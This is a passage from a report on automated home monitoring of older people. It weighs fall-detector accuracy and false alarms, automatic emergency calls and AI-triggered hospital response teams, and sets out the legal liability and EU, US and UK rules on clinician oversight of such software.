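The final phase will randomise patients to the agent or to usual care and measure hospital admissions, deaths and serious adverse events. Like the earlier heart failure trials, this comparison can't isolate the effect of a clinician's approval. That would require a third group, in which a clinician had to approve each of the agent's prescriptions. Kaiser Permanente, one of the two organisations running the trials, also plans to run the agents in "shadow mode", where software typically makes recommendations that nobody acts on. Comparing those recommendations with clinicians'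 prescriptions would show how often the two differ, and for which drugs, before any patient takes one chosen by software alone.

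## Automatic calls to emergency services

An automatic emergency call is less likely to injure someone directly than an automatic change to their tablets, because a crew examines the person before treating them. However, the signal that triggers the call is often wrong.

### From the fall to the ambulance

*How Google Pixel Watch knows when you fall* (Cormie, 2023) describes a typical sequence. Software checks the watch's motion data for a hard impact and for the arm movements people make as they fall. If the wearer then stays still for about 30 seconds, the watch vibrates, sounds an alarm and shows one button to ask for help and another to say she is fine. If she doesn't move or respond for about another minute, the watch calls the emergency services and shares its location.

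The wearer can cancel the call during the countdown. She has no clinical training, but if she is awake and thinking clearly, she knows better than any operator whether she is on the floor.

An ordinary emergency call handler answers the call and treats it like any other if the wearer can speak. If she can't, the handler may have only a location and a report of a fall, and may ring back before deciding how urgently to send a crew. The location may not show which flat she is in, and the crew can't learn from it who has a key.

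In the UK ambulance study described earlier, crews arrived an average of 1 hour 19 minutes after the fall, so the 90 seconds before the watch calls would be about 2% of the wait. A lost connection matters more than this delay, because the watch needs mobile or internet service. It also needs permission to share its location, and it can't call automatically in every country.

Pendant alarms call a staffed centre first, where an operator can send an ambulance. *Purchasing and Using Personal Emergency Response Systems (PERS)* explains that the operator can instead contact a helper the subscriber has chosen. Some alarms also call the centre automatically when they detect a fall. The centre can keep each subscriber's address and key-holder on file.

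*Home‐based monitoring of falls using wearable sensors in Parkinson's disease* covers 2,184 alarm subscribers, with and without Parkinson's disease. The call centre's records contained 3,463 confirmed falls, and in 70% of them nobody had pressed the alarm button. Some of those people would have got up by themselves or pressed the button a minute later, but others might have stayed on the floor.

The same subscribers averaged 4.36 false alarms each per year. If all of them subscribed for a full year, they had about 9,500 false alarms, and only about a quarter of the alerts were real falls. At the English average of £327 for a crew that treats someone at the scene, sending an ambulance to every false alarm would cost about £1,400 per subscriber a year. A watch that calls emergency services directly relies on the wearer to filter out false alarms, which suits an alert 70-year-old much better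 than someone who is deaf or has dementia.

### Fall detectors outside the laboratory

Fall detectors often do very well in laboratories. *Effectiveness of a Smartwatch App in Detecting Induced Falls* (Brew, 2022) tested an app on 22 healthy adults, most of them in their teens or twenties. A researcher pushed the blindfolded volunteers onto crash mats. The app identified falls by a brief drop in acceleration, then a sharp impact, then stillness, with thresholds adjusted to each volunteer during practice falls. It detected 174 of 226 falls (77%) and raised only three false alarms. The app's maker supplied the algorithm and is listed among the author affiliations.

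About 98% of the app's alerts were correct, but nearly half of the events in the test were falls. That percentage would probably be lower in ordinary life, where falls are rare among a huge number of harmless movements. Volunteers who know that a push is coming may also fall differently from an 85-year-old who catches a table on the way down.

In *Evaluation of Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Algorithms on Real-World Falls*, Bagalà, Becker and colleagues (2012) tested 13 published algorithms on recordings of 29 real falls, mostly by people with a rare brain disease that causes frequent falls. One of the algorithms had made no errors in earlier tests on simulated falls. On the real falls, the algorithms detected 57% on average, and the best detected 83%. In day-long recordings from three patients, each algorithm raised between 3 and 85 false alarms.

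Those algorithms are old, but training on real falls hasn't solved the problem either. The most promising method in *Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Using Machine Learning* detected over 80% of real falls but raised a false alarm every two hours. A high specificity can also be misleading. One method in the same study correctly classified 95.5% of the periods without a fall but still raised more than five false alarms an hour.

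Many studies don't measure false alarms over time. According to *costream* (2025), researchers usually cut recordings into short clips and check whether the software can tell which ones contain a fall. This tests whether it can recognise a fall at a known moment, but not how often it would raise a false alarm during a day of housework. Recordings of real falls are also scarce. Bagalà and colleagues estimated that capturing 100 falls would take about 100,000 days of monitoring.

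More recent work has found similar gaps. Yasmin, Mahmud and colleagues (2025) report in *Enhancing Real-World Fall Detection Using Commodity Devices* that accuracy drops when software trained on stored data runs live, and that watches and phones still struggle to detect soft falls, such as sliding slowly off a chair. An older person may be just as unable to get up after a soft fall as after a hard one. Rice, Peeler and colleagues (2025) report in *Development and Validation of a Fall Detection System for Older Adults* that current devices don't accurately detect falls from wheelchairs. According to *The technological frontier in fall management for older adults with dementia*, most wearable detectors for people with dementia have been tested only on healthy volunteers.

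*Real-world feasibility of privacy-preserving, non-wearable AI for real-time fall detection* (Kamo, Oyama and colleagues, 2026) describes the most recent real-world test, in a Japanese care home for people with Parkinson's disease and related conditions. The team fitted ceiling cameras in seven residents' rooms. Software reduced each image to 18 points on the body and raised an alert when the points moved as they would in a fall. Two researchers then watched all the video without knowing what the software or the staff had reported.

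Six residents, whose median age was 75, fell 74 times. The software detected 39 of these falls (53%). Staff recorded only 21 (28%), even though they worked in the building, but some of the unrecorded falls were presumably minor.

The researchers updated the software partway through the study. The published totals imply that it detected 40% of falls before the update and 68% afterwards. False alarms also became more frequent, rising from about one every eight days to one every four and a half days. The two phases involved different residents, so the update may not explain the whole change.

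A phone did better on false alarms. *A smartphone-based online system for fall detection with alert notifications* followed 23 people at raised risk of falling for 2,070 days and reported 45 false alarms, about 19 of which were stumbles.

| Study | Who fell | Falls detected | False alarms per person |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Brew | Healthy volunteers, staged falls | 77% | 3 in the whole test |
| Bagalà and colleagues | Mostly people with a rare brain disease | 57% on average | 3 to 85 a day |
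| Kamo and colleagues, after the update | Care-home residents | 68% | One every 4.5 days |
| *A smartphone-based online system* | People at raised risk of falling | 73% | One every 46 days |

About 42% of the updated camera's alerts and 37.5% of the phone's were real. But both studies were of people who fall unusually often. The care-home residents fell about once every three and a half days. If the detection and false alarm rates were the same for someone who falls once a year, only about 1% of the camera's alerts and 8% of the phone's would be real, far below the 50% in the earlier worked example of a fall.

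Many people who fall don't need an ambulance. According to *Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system*, about half of older people who fall can't get up without help. If the other half need no help, only about 4% of the phone's alerts would come from someone who does.

This is why the chance to cancel matters so much. Of 100 such alerts, 4 come from people who need help and 96 from people who don't. If 95% of the 96 cancel, about 5 unneeded calls go through alongside the 4 needed ones, and 45% of the calls are justified. If only 80% cancel, perhaps because some don't notice the alarm, the share falls to 17%. (Both figures assume that nobody who needs help cancels by mistake, which is optimistic for people with dementia.)

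### False calls at the dispatch centre

If the wearer doesn't cancel an automatic alert, it goes to an emergency call handler. Dispatchers in Waukesha County, Wisconsin, received more than 300 accidental alerts in one weekend in 2023, according to Route Fifty's *Call centers continue to field AI-generated 911 calls*. Each accidental alert occupies a handler who could be answering another call.

That count doesn't separate older people at home from drivers, skiers or anyone else, so it can't show whether monitoring older people would lead to a similarly large number of calls. Chapter's guide to the Apple Watch quotes Apple's guidance that more active wearers are more likely to set off fall detection by accident. On that basis, retired people should produce fewer false calls than skiers.

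Older people don't always trigger fewer false alarms, though. The detector in *Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system* raised no false alarms among young adults but ten in 214 hours among care-home residents. Older people may drop into a chair or bump a sensor against a walking frame in ways that resemble a fall. The alarm subscribers' rate of 4.36 false alarms a year is probably the more useful guide for a home service, because they wore a commercial device in ordinary life. But a dispatch centre can't use that rate to predict how many false calls it will get from watches, which have a countdown and different software.

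Route Fifty describes US emergency centres that are starting to use software to sort incoming calls and redirect those that aren't urgent. One policy expert it interviewed wants human operators to keep making the final decision. If they do, a person still reviews each automatic call, but that person works for the public emergency service and knows nothing about the caller's health.

### Asking the patient to confirm

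A system with a countdown calls emergency services unless the person objects before it ends. In a trial in Valladolid, Spain, the system instead called the emergency service only if the person confirmed the problem.

In *Randomized Controlled Trial to Assess the Feasibility of a Novel Clinical Decision*, Alcoceba-Herrero, Coco-Martín and colleagues (2024) randomised 342 people isolating at home with COVID-19. Everyone received the usual telephone calls from their health centre and reported symptoms through an app. Half were also meant to receive a smartwatch that measured heart rate, breathing rate and temperature, and a finger clip that measured blood oxygen. In all, 247 people completed the study, 103 of them with the devices. Most losses in the device group were due to problems delivering the equipment.

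Software raised a severe alert if, for example, a patient's oxygen fell below 92%, their heart rate passed 120 or they took more than 30 breaths a minute. It also asked the patient questions that might explain an odd reading, such as whether they were exercising. The devices produced 60,618 alerts, nearly 600 per patient:

| What happened | Alerts |
|---|---:|
| Software closed the alert as technical | 57,657 |
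| Health centre staff handled a mild or moderate alert | 2,556 |
| Health centre staff handled a severe alert that the patient had not confirmed | 400 |
| Software passed a severe alert to the emergency service after the patient confirmed it | 5 |

The emergency service called all five patients who had confirmed a severe alert and judged that none needed further care. For the other 400 severe alerts, staff looked at the patient's data and decided the change was temporary. They also called the patient in 67% of these cases.

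Alcoceba-Herrero and colleagues conclude that no severe alert led to an unnecessary escalation. This is hard to reconcile with the five calls, since the emergency service found nothing to treat in any of them. The mistakes were minor because a telephone call resolved each one, but an automatic rule that sent an ambulance immediately would have led to five unnecessary trips.

The more serious limit is that nobody in either group developed pneumonia, went to hospital or died. The researchers attribute the mild illness to vaccination. The trial shows that software and staff can handle a great many alerts about people who turn out to be fine, but not whether they would have recognised someone who was dying.

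The patients also differed from the people a home monitoring service most needs to protect. Anyone over 15 could join, except people who lacked the skills to use the app or had cognitive impairment that might prevent them from taking part.

Low oxygen can cause confusion, so the patients who most need help may be unable to confirm an alert. In Valladolid, an unconfirmed severe alert would have gone to the health centre staff. They read the milder alerts during working hours, and if they handled unconfirmed severe alerts on the same schedule, a patient who became confused on Friday night could have waited until Monday for a response.

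Calling an ambulance for every unconfirmed alert would have been a poor remedy, resulting in 400 call-outs for 103 people, none of whom became seriously ill. Oxygen and breathing readings from cheap devices are too unreliable to justify sending an ambulance just because an alert goes unanswered. A second reading and a telephone call would remove most false alerts, as long as someone is on duty to make the call.

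### South Korea's direct link to 119

South Korea connects homes directly to 119, its emergency number for fire and ambulance, on a large scale. *A Study on the Feasibility of IoT and AI-based elderly care system* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes the home equipment, a unit with a screen that collects data from sensors around the home. When the unit detects an emergency such as a fire or fall, it reports to 119 automatically and alerts a care worker and the person's guardian at the same time. It also has buttons for calling 119, calling the care worker and cancelling, and its battery can last more than 48 hours in a power cut.

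The service is for people living alone whom the authorities consider vulnerable. In Gyeonggi Province, which surrounds Seoul, it had 26,687 recipients in early 2023, according to Asia Business Daily's *Gyeonggi-do Expands Emergency Safety Assurance Service Support to 30,987 Recipients*. The service and 119 together identified 3,243 real emergencies in 2022, or about 12 for every 100 recipients. The province planned to have 98 staff once it reached 30,987 recipients, so each would look after about 316 people.

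More detailed figures come from the city of Seongnam, in the same province, where 5,863 people have the equipment. Asia Business Daily's *Seongnam City Earns 'A Grade' in Emergency Safety Reassurance Service* reports 836 emergency responses from January to September 2025. The 119 emergency service arranged a transfer to hospital in 574 cases, and the fire service responded to a detected fire in the other 262.

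These numbers show that the system summons help for many people, but neither report gives the number of false calls. In Seongnam, the hospital transfers and fire responses add up to 836, so the total includes no cases in which an ambulance found the person well. Such trips surely happen, so the city probably counts them elsewhere or not at all. In the small Korean voice programme described earlier, speech recognition errors caused all three connections to the emergency centre.

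If Seongnam's devices raised false alarms as often as the devices in the Parkinson's study, they would have produced about 19,000 in those nine months, compared with 574 hospital transfers. The 119 service seems unlikely to send crews to nearly that many. Either the Korean devices are much less sensitive, or recipients, care workers and 119 staff screen out most alarms before a crew leaves. The published counts are consistent with both explanations, so they don't show that a direct link works without human filtering.

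A fire disabled the city's computer network on 26 September 2025, leaving the city without the system. Staff began checking on all 5,863 people every day by telephone or in person. The 16 emergency staff would each have had to check on about 366 people a day, so they presumably had help from automated calls or other workers.

### The case for calling without a check

The usual argument for a direct call is that people come to harm while they wait. Bagalà and colleagues cite a finding that half of older people who lie on the floor for a long time die within six months, even when the fall didn't injure them. Frailty probably explains much of this, but the earlier evidence on long lies suggests the wait causes some of the harm.

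The need for quick help after a fall is mostly an argument for automatic detection. A woman who has fallen and can't reach her alarm pendant may lie on the floor until someone visits in the morning, and a detector could save her those hours. An operator who spends a minute talking to her before calling emergency services adds little delay. This check becomes dangerous when the monitoring centre is slow to answer or the operator takes silence to mean that nothing is wrong.

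In cardiac arrest, by contrast, even a one-minute check before the call can reduce the chance of survival. Larsen and colleagues (1993) studied patients in King County, Washington, who had a relatively good chance of survival. They estimated that this chance starts at 67% and drops by 5.5 percentage points for every minute without chest compressions, a shock or advanced care. If a crew reached someone after eight minutes and nobody had helped before then, the chance would be about 23%. Another minute for a check would reduce it to 17.5%, so about a quarter of the people who would have survived would die. An older person who collapses alone has a lower chance from the start.

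According to Route Fifty, US regulators have approved a Google watch feature that calls emergency services when it detects that the wearer's pulse has stopped. Shah and colleagues (2025) tested the feature and recorded one unintended emergency call for about every 22 years of use. The watch detected 67% of cases in which researchers stopped the pulse in a volunteer's arm to imitate cardiac arrest.

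Suppose that one wearer in 300 has a cardiac arrest each year and the watch performs equally well on real arrests. About 5% of its calls would then be genuine. The rule for automatic action would allow these calls if the benefit of a correct call is more than about 20 times the harm of a false one. A fair chance of saving a life could easily meet that threshold. A fall detector with the same share of genuine alerts would be much harder to justify, because most people who fall can wait a few minutes.

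### When software summons a hospital team

The strongest recent result in favor of removing clinician review before a response comes from hospitals. Nahass and colleagues (*NEJM AI*, 2026) evaluated software that summons a rapid response team, critical care staff who go to any patient who is getting worse. RWJBarnabas Health (2026), the US hospital group where the researchers worked, reports the main results.

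The software calculates a score from vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments and age, and updates it every 15 minutes. According to Becker's Hospital Review, patients with a score of 60 or more out of 100 are in the highest-risk group. When a patient enters this group, the software messages the response team directly on their mobile devices (HIT Consultant, 2026). The team doesn't have to wait for a nurse or doctor on the ward to notice the problem and decide to call.

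The study covered 23,132 high-risk patients in 11 hospitals. After the hospitals introduced the system, the death rate in this group fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. The team was called out in 37.5% of stays, up from 25.3%, but transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly.

After adjusting for differences between patients, the odds of death were 18% lower. The raw percentages imply a drop of about 24%, so changes in the mix of patients probably account for part of the improvement. Other changes over time could account for more. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Xi, 2026) therefore describes an association. The hospitals had also trained their staff and added alerts to patients' records, and the researchers credit the notifications and these changes together.

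An earlier hospital study supports the idea that speed was part of the explanation. In *Automated alert and activation of medical emergency team using early warning score*, automatic activation shortened the time between a patient's abnormal readings and the call to the team, and deaths among the patients the team treated fell. That study also compared periods before and after the switch to automatic activation.

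These results may not apply to people at home. A hospital team is already on duty and minutes away, so responding to a false call takes a short walk and a few minutes' assessment, while an ambulance crew may spend an hour on one. Nearly a quarter of the high-risk hospital patients died, whereas serious events are rare on any given day at home. The hospital score also uses blood tests and nurses' observations, which a watch doesn't have.

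Even with all that information, the score is often wrong. Stanford Hospital used the same score with an alert threshold of 65. According to *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, about a fifth of the alerts were correct, and the score predicted about a fifth of the events it was meant to. Stanford sent each alert to the patient's nurse and doctor, who then met and went through a checklist.

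In New Jersey, the software called for an expert automatically, but critical care staff still assessed the patient and chose the treatment. The closest equivalent for Mrs Pell would be an alert that goes straight to a staffed heart failure unit without waiting for her or a relative to ring. Sending an ambulance without anyone speaking to her is a bigger step, and the hospital evidence doesn't cover it.

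### What to do when nobody answers

An operator can speak to the older person first, with the system sending help by default if nobody answers within a set time. This is the simplest way to involve a person without letting the lack of an answer prevent a response. A tired operator, a full queue or a broken speaker then leads to an unnecessary visit instead of a missed emergency.

The figures for alarm subscribers give a rough idea of when it is worthwhile to send an ambulance to everyone who doesn't answer the operator. About 27 of every 100 alerts were real falls, and perhaps 13 of those people couldn't get up without help. Suppose 4 of the 13 can't answer. At the threshold of one justified call-out in 11, sending ambulances is worthwhile as long as no more than 40 of the other 87 people also fail to answer. Most people who are well and wearing an alarm should manage to reply, so sending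 an ambulance by default when someone doesn't reply after a detected fall looks reasonable. It would be much less reasonable for a group with poor hearing, unless the service also used lights or vibration.

The choice of trigger also affects the risk of false alarms. *From Companion to Guardian* (2026) describes a prototype robot dog that watches over an older person and starts a 60-second spoken check if it detects signs such as lying down or closed eyes. If the person doesn't say "okay" or press a button, the robot enters emergency mode. Someone who sleeps through the check while napping on the sofa might therefore trigger a false alarm. The paper suggests adding a second spoken prompt and considering the time of day and whether the person is on a bed or sofa.

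Software should treat silence differently depending on the alert. After a hard impact followed by stillness, a minute without an answer is worrying. After one low oxygen reading or a missed text message, silence usually means little, as the trials in Valladolid and the US Pacific Northwest found. For these weaker signals, the software could sensibly repeat the measurement, call the person and then try one of their contacts before involving an ambulance.

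A neighbour or trained community responder can often arrive before an ambulance. Many people who fall mainly need help getting up. Rice and colleagues report that older wheelchair users spend an average of nine minutes on the floor after a fall, and that 80% need help to recover. If the person is awake, uninjured and only stuck, a responder with a key and some training in lifting may be enough, leaving the ambulance free for someone else.

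A neighbour can also be out, or can miss a broken hip and make it worse by lifting the person. If the service contacts the neighbour and waits, it adds another check before the ambulance is sent, carried out by someone less reliable. One remedy is to send the ambulance anyway after a time limit. If the older person doesn't answer at all, it is safer to alert the neighbour and the ambulance service at the same time and let the neighbour call off the crew, much like the operator's veto in the earlier worked example. None of the studies above compares these designs directly, so the choice of time limit still rests on judgement.

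Mrs Pell's wrist detector would open a line to the alarm centre. If she said that she had only dropped into her chair too hard, the operator would close the alert. If she did not answer within a minute, the system would alert the ambulance service and a neighbour who has her key. The neighbour would probably arrive well before the crew, and could tell the centre that Mrs Pell was in the garden or have the door open when the ambulance came.

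## Who answers for a wrong decision

Suppose Mrs Pell gains 2.3 kg in three days, the software gives her a low risk score, and a nurse accepts the score without ringing her. Two days later she dies at home of heart failure. Her family could sue the nurse, the nurse's employer, the software company, or the alarm company if it mishandled a signal.

Courts have decided very few cases like this one. Mello and Guha reviewed US judgments in 2024 and found only 51 about physical injuries involving software of any kind, hardly any of which concerned AI. Lawyers mostly have to argue from older cases about doctors, ambulances and fire alarms.

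### The nurse accepts a low score

An English court would ask whether a responsible body of nurses would have accepted what the nurse did. That test comes from *Bolam v Friern Hospital* (1957), and since *Bolitho* (1997) the accepted practice must also have a logical basis. The low score alone would not be a defence, because Mrs Pell's weight gain had passed the European guideline's warning threshold and the nurse could see it. If the service had told its nurses to close low scores without looking at the readings, the service would bear more of the fault. In either case the employer normally pays the compensation, though the nurse could still face her professional regulator.

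The family would also have to show that a phone call would probably have saved Mrs Pell. In the 1960s case *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital*, a casualty doctor negligently sent a man home without examining him, and the man died of arsenic poisoning. His widow lost because treatment would have come too late anyway. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's delay reduced a patient's chance of being cured of cancer from 42% to 25%. The patient lost too, because he would probably not have been cured even without the delay.

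This rule makes it hard to win a claim over a missed heart failure alert in England. If a careless service ignored alerts from 100 patients who then died, and prompt treatment would have saved 25 of them, all 100 families could lose, because each patient would probably have died even with treatment. Some US states allow claims for the lost chance of survival, as the highest court in Massachusetts decided in 2008.

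A wrong score doesn't prove that the software was defective. The test in the earlier heart failure example misses a fifth of real events even when it works as designed. The family would have a better claim against the manufacturer if the software performed worse than the company had promised, or if part of it had stopped working, as happened with the Philips heart-recording service.

Such claims are about to become easier in the EU. Member states must apply a new Product Liability Directive to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and lets courts presume a defect when the technology is so complex that the injured person would find it excessively difficult to prove one. The nurse's mistake doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the family, although the manufacturer may be able to recover some of the money from the nurse's employer. Britain's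 Consumer Protection Act 1987 also makes manufacturers liable without proof of carelessness, but lawyers disagree about whether it covers software sold by itself.

In the US, much of a manufacturer's liability depends on how its device reached the market. The Supreme Court has barred most state-law claims over devices that passed the FDA's full approval process (*Riegel v. Medtronic*, 2008). It had earlier allowed claims over devices that the FDA cleared because they resembled existing ones (*Medtronic v. Lohr*, 1996), and a lot of monitoring software is cleared this way. Many states also let a manufacturer meet its duty to warn by warning the clinician instead of the patient, so involving a clinician can reduce the manufacturer's duty to the patient.

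### The nurse overrides a correct score

If the software rates Mrs Pell as high risk and the nurse closes the alert, the family's claim against the nurse and her employer is stronger, because the service's own records show it had a warning.

Bernstein and colleagues (2025) tested how an AI warning might affect US jurors by giving 1,334 adults an invented lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. When the abnormality was a brain bleed and the radiologist had used no AI, 56% sided with the patient. This fell to 50% if an AI system had also missed the bleed, and rose to 73% if the system had flagged it. Participants judged the radiologist less harshly when told how often the system raised false alarms. They were reading a summary online, so real juries might react differently, but a nurse could reasonably conclude that ignoring a correct warning is the riskier mistake.

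An override is much easier to defend if the nurse wrote down a good reason at the time. For example, she might have noted that she rang Mrs Pell, learned that Mrs Pell had weighed herself in a heavy coat, and asked her to weigh herself again. The clinicians in the Philadelphia blood pressure study rarely recorded why they had changed nothing, so most of them would have had little evidence to show a court.

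Fear of being sued can also worsen reviewers' decisions. If overriding a warning is legally riskier than accepting it, nurses will tend to accept warnings they doubt. In the earlier formula, this lowers *r*, the share of false alerts that the reviewer rejects.

### No nurse sees the alert

If the software closed the alert by itself, the family would seek redress mainly from the service that allowed this. The service would have to explain why it chose the software, who approved the threshold, and whether anyone checked the closed alerts. If comparable services had a nurse look at such alerts, the family could allege that the lack of review was itself negligent. A service that bought software for use under supervision and then let it run unsupervised would be in a particularly weak position. The law firm Osborne Clarke warns in *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech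 and digital health* (2026) that a company that changes an AI tool's purpose may also take on the developer's legal duties.

Alarm companies can't escape liability just because their operators have no medical training. In *Darnley v Croydon Health Services* (2018), a hospital receptionist told a man with a head injury that he would wait up to five hours, although a nurse would have seen him within about 30 minutes. He left and suffered brain damage, and the UK Supreme Court held the hospital trust liable. In *Kent v Griffiths* (2000), an ambulance service was liable for an unexplained delay in reaching a woman with asthma after it had accepted the call. An alarm operator who promises help but forgets to send it would probably face a similar claim.

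A contract gives the company limited protection. British consumer law doesn't let a business exclude liability for death or injury caused by its own negligence. In *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), a dispatcher at a fire-alarm company had disregarded signals from a burning skyscraper. New York's highest court held that the alarm company's contract could protect it from claims of ordinary negligence, but not of gross negligence.

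Regulators can also act without waiting for a family to sue. In December 2025, the UK communications regulator Ofcom fined Virgin Media £23.8 million for failing to protect telecare customers while it replaced old telephone lines. The company had disconnected some of these customers.

| | Nurse accepts a wrong low score | Nurse overrides a correct high score | No nurse sees the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
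| **Nurse** | Possibly, if the readings called for a check | More likely, unless she had a good reason | No |
| **Service** | Usually pays for the nurse's mistake, and answers for bad protocols | Same | Answers for its choice of software, settings and audits |
| **Manufacturer** | If the software was defective | Unlikely, unless the display misled the nurse | If the software was defective or its warnings were inadequate |
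| **Alarm company** | Only if it mishandled a signal | Only if it mishandled a signal | Only if it mishandled a signal |

### The case for naming a clinician

Many people involved in home monitoring don't know who is supposed to act on the data. *Exploring the Role of Active Assisted Living in the Continuum of Care* (Bin Noon, Hanjahanja-Phiri and colleagues, 2023) reports on 18 interviews with care organisations, technology companies and potential users or their advocates in Canada and the US. Participants worried about accountability and liability, and the researchers concluded that services need to define who may see the data and who must respond.

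The obvious remedy is to name a clinician for each decision. A bereaved family can ask her what she saw and why she didn't ring. She has a reason to be careful because she could lose her professional registration. Lawyers also know how to prove that a clinician was careless, whereas proving that software was defective can require expensive experts and access to the manufacturer's data.

Madeleine Elish set out the main objection in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system often absorbs the blame in a similar way, which protects the technology and the company behind it, even when the operator had little control over what happened. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to fly by hand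 in conditions they had little practice with.

A monitoring nurse could easily be held responsible for a decision she didn't have time to make properly. In a hypothetical service with 500 patients, a proper review of each day's alerts takes 11 hours, but the only nurse works an eight-hour shift. If she closes 60 alerts after a glance and one of those patients dies, the log will show her name beside the decision, but not that the service gave her more work than she could do properly.

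A nurse can face criminal and professional penalties for a wrong decision, although defenders of clinician review are right that the employer usually bears the financial loss. In 2015, a jury convicted Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a trainee doctor in Leicester, of gross negligence manslaughter after a six-year-old boy died of sepsis. She had been covering for absent colleagues, and a computer failure had delayed the boy's blood results by several hours. The High Court struck her off the medical register in 2018. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision a few months later, partly because the hospital's own failings were relevant to how severely she should be punished, but her conviction remained.

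Elish's argument counts only against bad review. A nurse with enough time, the right information and the power to change the outcome makes the decision herself, so it is fair to hold her responsible for it. But this kind of review is expensive, and a service that can't afford the nursing time for it shouldn't claim the legal and moral protection of having a clinician in charge.

Some decisions also have no individual reviewer. When a defibrillator gives a shock, accountability can fall on the people who designed it, chose its settings and checked how it performed. A monitoring service could assign responsibility for its automatic rules in the same way, by recording who approved each rule and who must review its results. A family could then question the person who decided that alerts below a certain score would get no call. That would be more useful than questioning a nurse who could not change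 the rule.

The systems in sustained use still leave action to people, and uncertainty about responsibility may be one reason. Ragusa and colleagues suggest that software that only alerts or recommends can reach routine use more easily because a person remains responsible for the last step, though they don't claim to have shown that this is the cause.

### EU law

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk, but it doesn't ban automatic responses or require a person to approve each one. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can be high-risk. The first is to be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an independent assessment before sale. Most medical software above the lowest risk class is in this group. The second is to be used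 for one of several listed sensitive purposes, which include dispatching emergency services.

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override a result and stop the system safely. The manufacturer has to make this possible, and oversight must suit the risk and the system's level of autonomy. A veto could therefore be enough for some actions. The law requires two people to confirm a result only for certain uses of remote biometric identification. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

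These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including emergency dispatch, and to 2 August 2028 for medical devices and other regulated products. The main reason was a lack of technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had been published by then.

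Older systems may be exempt for much longer. A model already on the market when the duties begin has to comply only if its design changes significantly, and the manufacturer can keep selling new units of it. A private company could therefore still be selling an unchanged 2027 fall detector in the 2030s without meeting the oversight rules. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

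It isn't clear whether a watch that calls an ambulance counts as emergency dispatch. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give no example of a home alarm or a wearable. Software that ranks incoming emergency calls is high-risk, even if a human call handler makes the final decision. So is a wildfire system that triggers the dispatch of firefighters, but not a system that only transcribes calls. A watch that rings the emergency number resembles a caller more than a dispatcher, since a person still decides whether to send a crew. A device whose signal sends an ambulance without that decision would be closer to the wildfire example.

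The same guidelines would class software as high-risk if a local authority used it to decide who gets scarce home-care hours. New legal duties could therefore apply if a service bought a monitoring score to prompt phone calls and the local authority began using it to allocate care.

Adding a clinician doesn't take a system out of the AI Act's high-risk class, as Osborne Clarke points out. The Act requires human oversight because a system is in that class. Osborne Clarke also expects emergency triage software that is a medical device to fall under both the medical device rules and the AI Act. The July 2026 regulation simplifies this somewhat by letting the manufacturer follow the medical device procedure for its assessment. The rules could change again, because the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would revise the medical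 device rules and the AI Act's list of product laws.

Since 2018, Article 22 of Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people a right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone and that have a legal or similarly significant effect on them. Refusing someone treatment would surely qualify, but asking them to repeat a blood pressure reading would not. If such a decision uses health data, the service needs safeguards and either the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

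Having a nurse press "accept" may not be enough to avoid the EU's rule on automated decisions. Under guidance from European data protection authorities, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's highest court held that a company's calculation of a credit score was itself an automated decision if a bank relied heavily on the score when deciding whether to lend. The same reasoning could apply to a health risk score that nurses almost always follow, though no court seems to have tested this.

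### US and UK law

In the US, unlike under the EU's AI Act, a clinician's role can determine whether software is regulated as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts some decision support software if it advises a health professional who can independently review the basis for its advice. In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on this exemption to say it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against otherwise exempt software that offers a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate.

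Much remote monitoring software still falls outside the exemption. The law does not exempt software that analyses a pattern or signal from a device such as a heart monitor, or software that advises patients instead of professionals. The FDA also treats software support for urgent decisions as a device function, because the clinician may not have time to check the software's reasoning. Software that sends alerts a nurse must act on within minutes is therefore likely to need FDA review, even though the nurse approves the response.

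Medicare's rules require contact with the patient but don't require anyone to review each alert. Its standard monthly payment for managing a monitored patient requires at least 20 minutes of staff time and a live conversation with the patient or a carer. A code introduced in January 2026 pays for 10 to 19 minutes and also requires a live conversation. A service could meet these rules with one phone call a month while software handled every alert in between. Even this contact doesn't always happen. The health department's inspector general found that about 43% of monitored Medicare patients in 2022 didn't receive every part of the service, which includes setting up the device, supplying it and managing treatment.

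The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the country's rule on automated decisions. Since 5 February 2026, organisations have had more freedom to let software make significant decisions, as long as people can find out about the decision, challenge it and ask for a human to step in. Decisions that use health data remain under tighter limits, similar to the EU's. Under the act, a decision is solely automated if no person had "meaningful" involvement in it, so in Britain, too, a decision that a person approves with a token click still counts as solely automated.

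| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| EU limits on solely automated decisions | In force since 25 May 2018 |
| Revised FDA guidance on decision support | January 2026 |
| Medicare payment for 10 to 19 minutes of staff time | 1 January 2026 |
| UK's revised rule on automated decisions | 5 February 2026 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Products reaching the market after 9 December 2026 |
| AI Act duties for emergency dispatch and other listed uses | 2 December 2027 |
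| AI Act duties for medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

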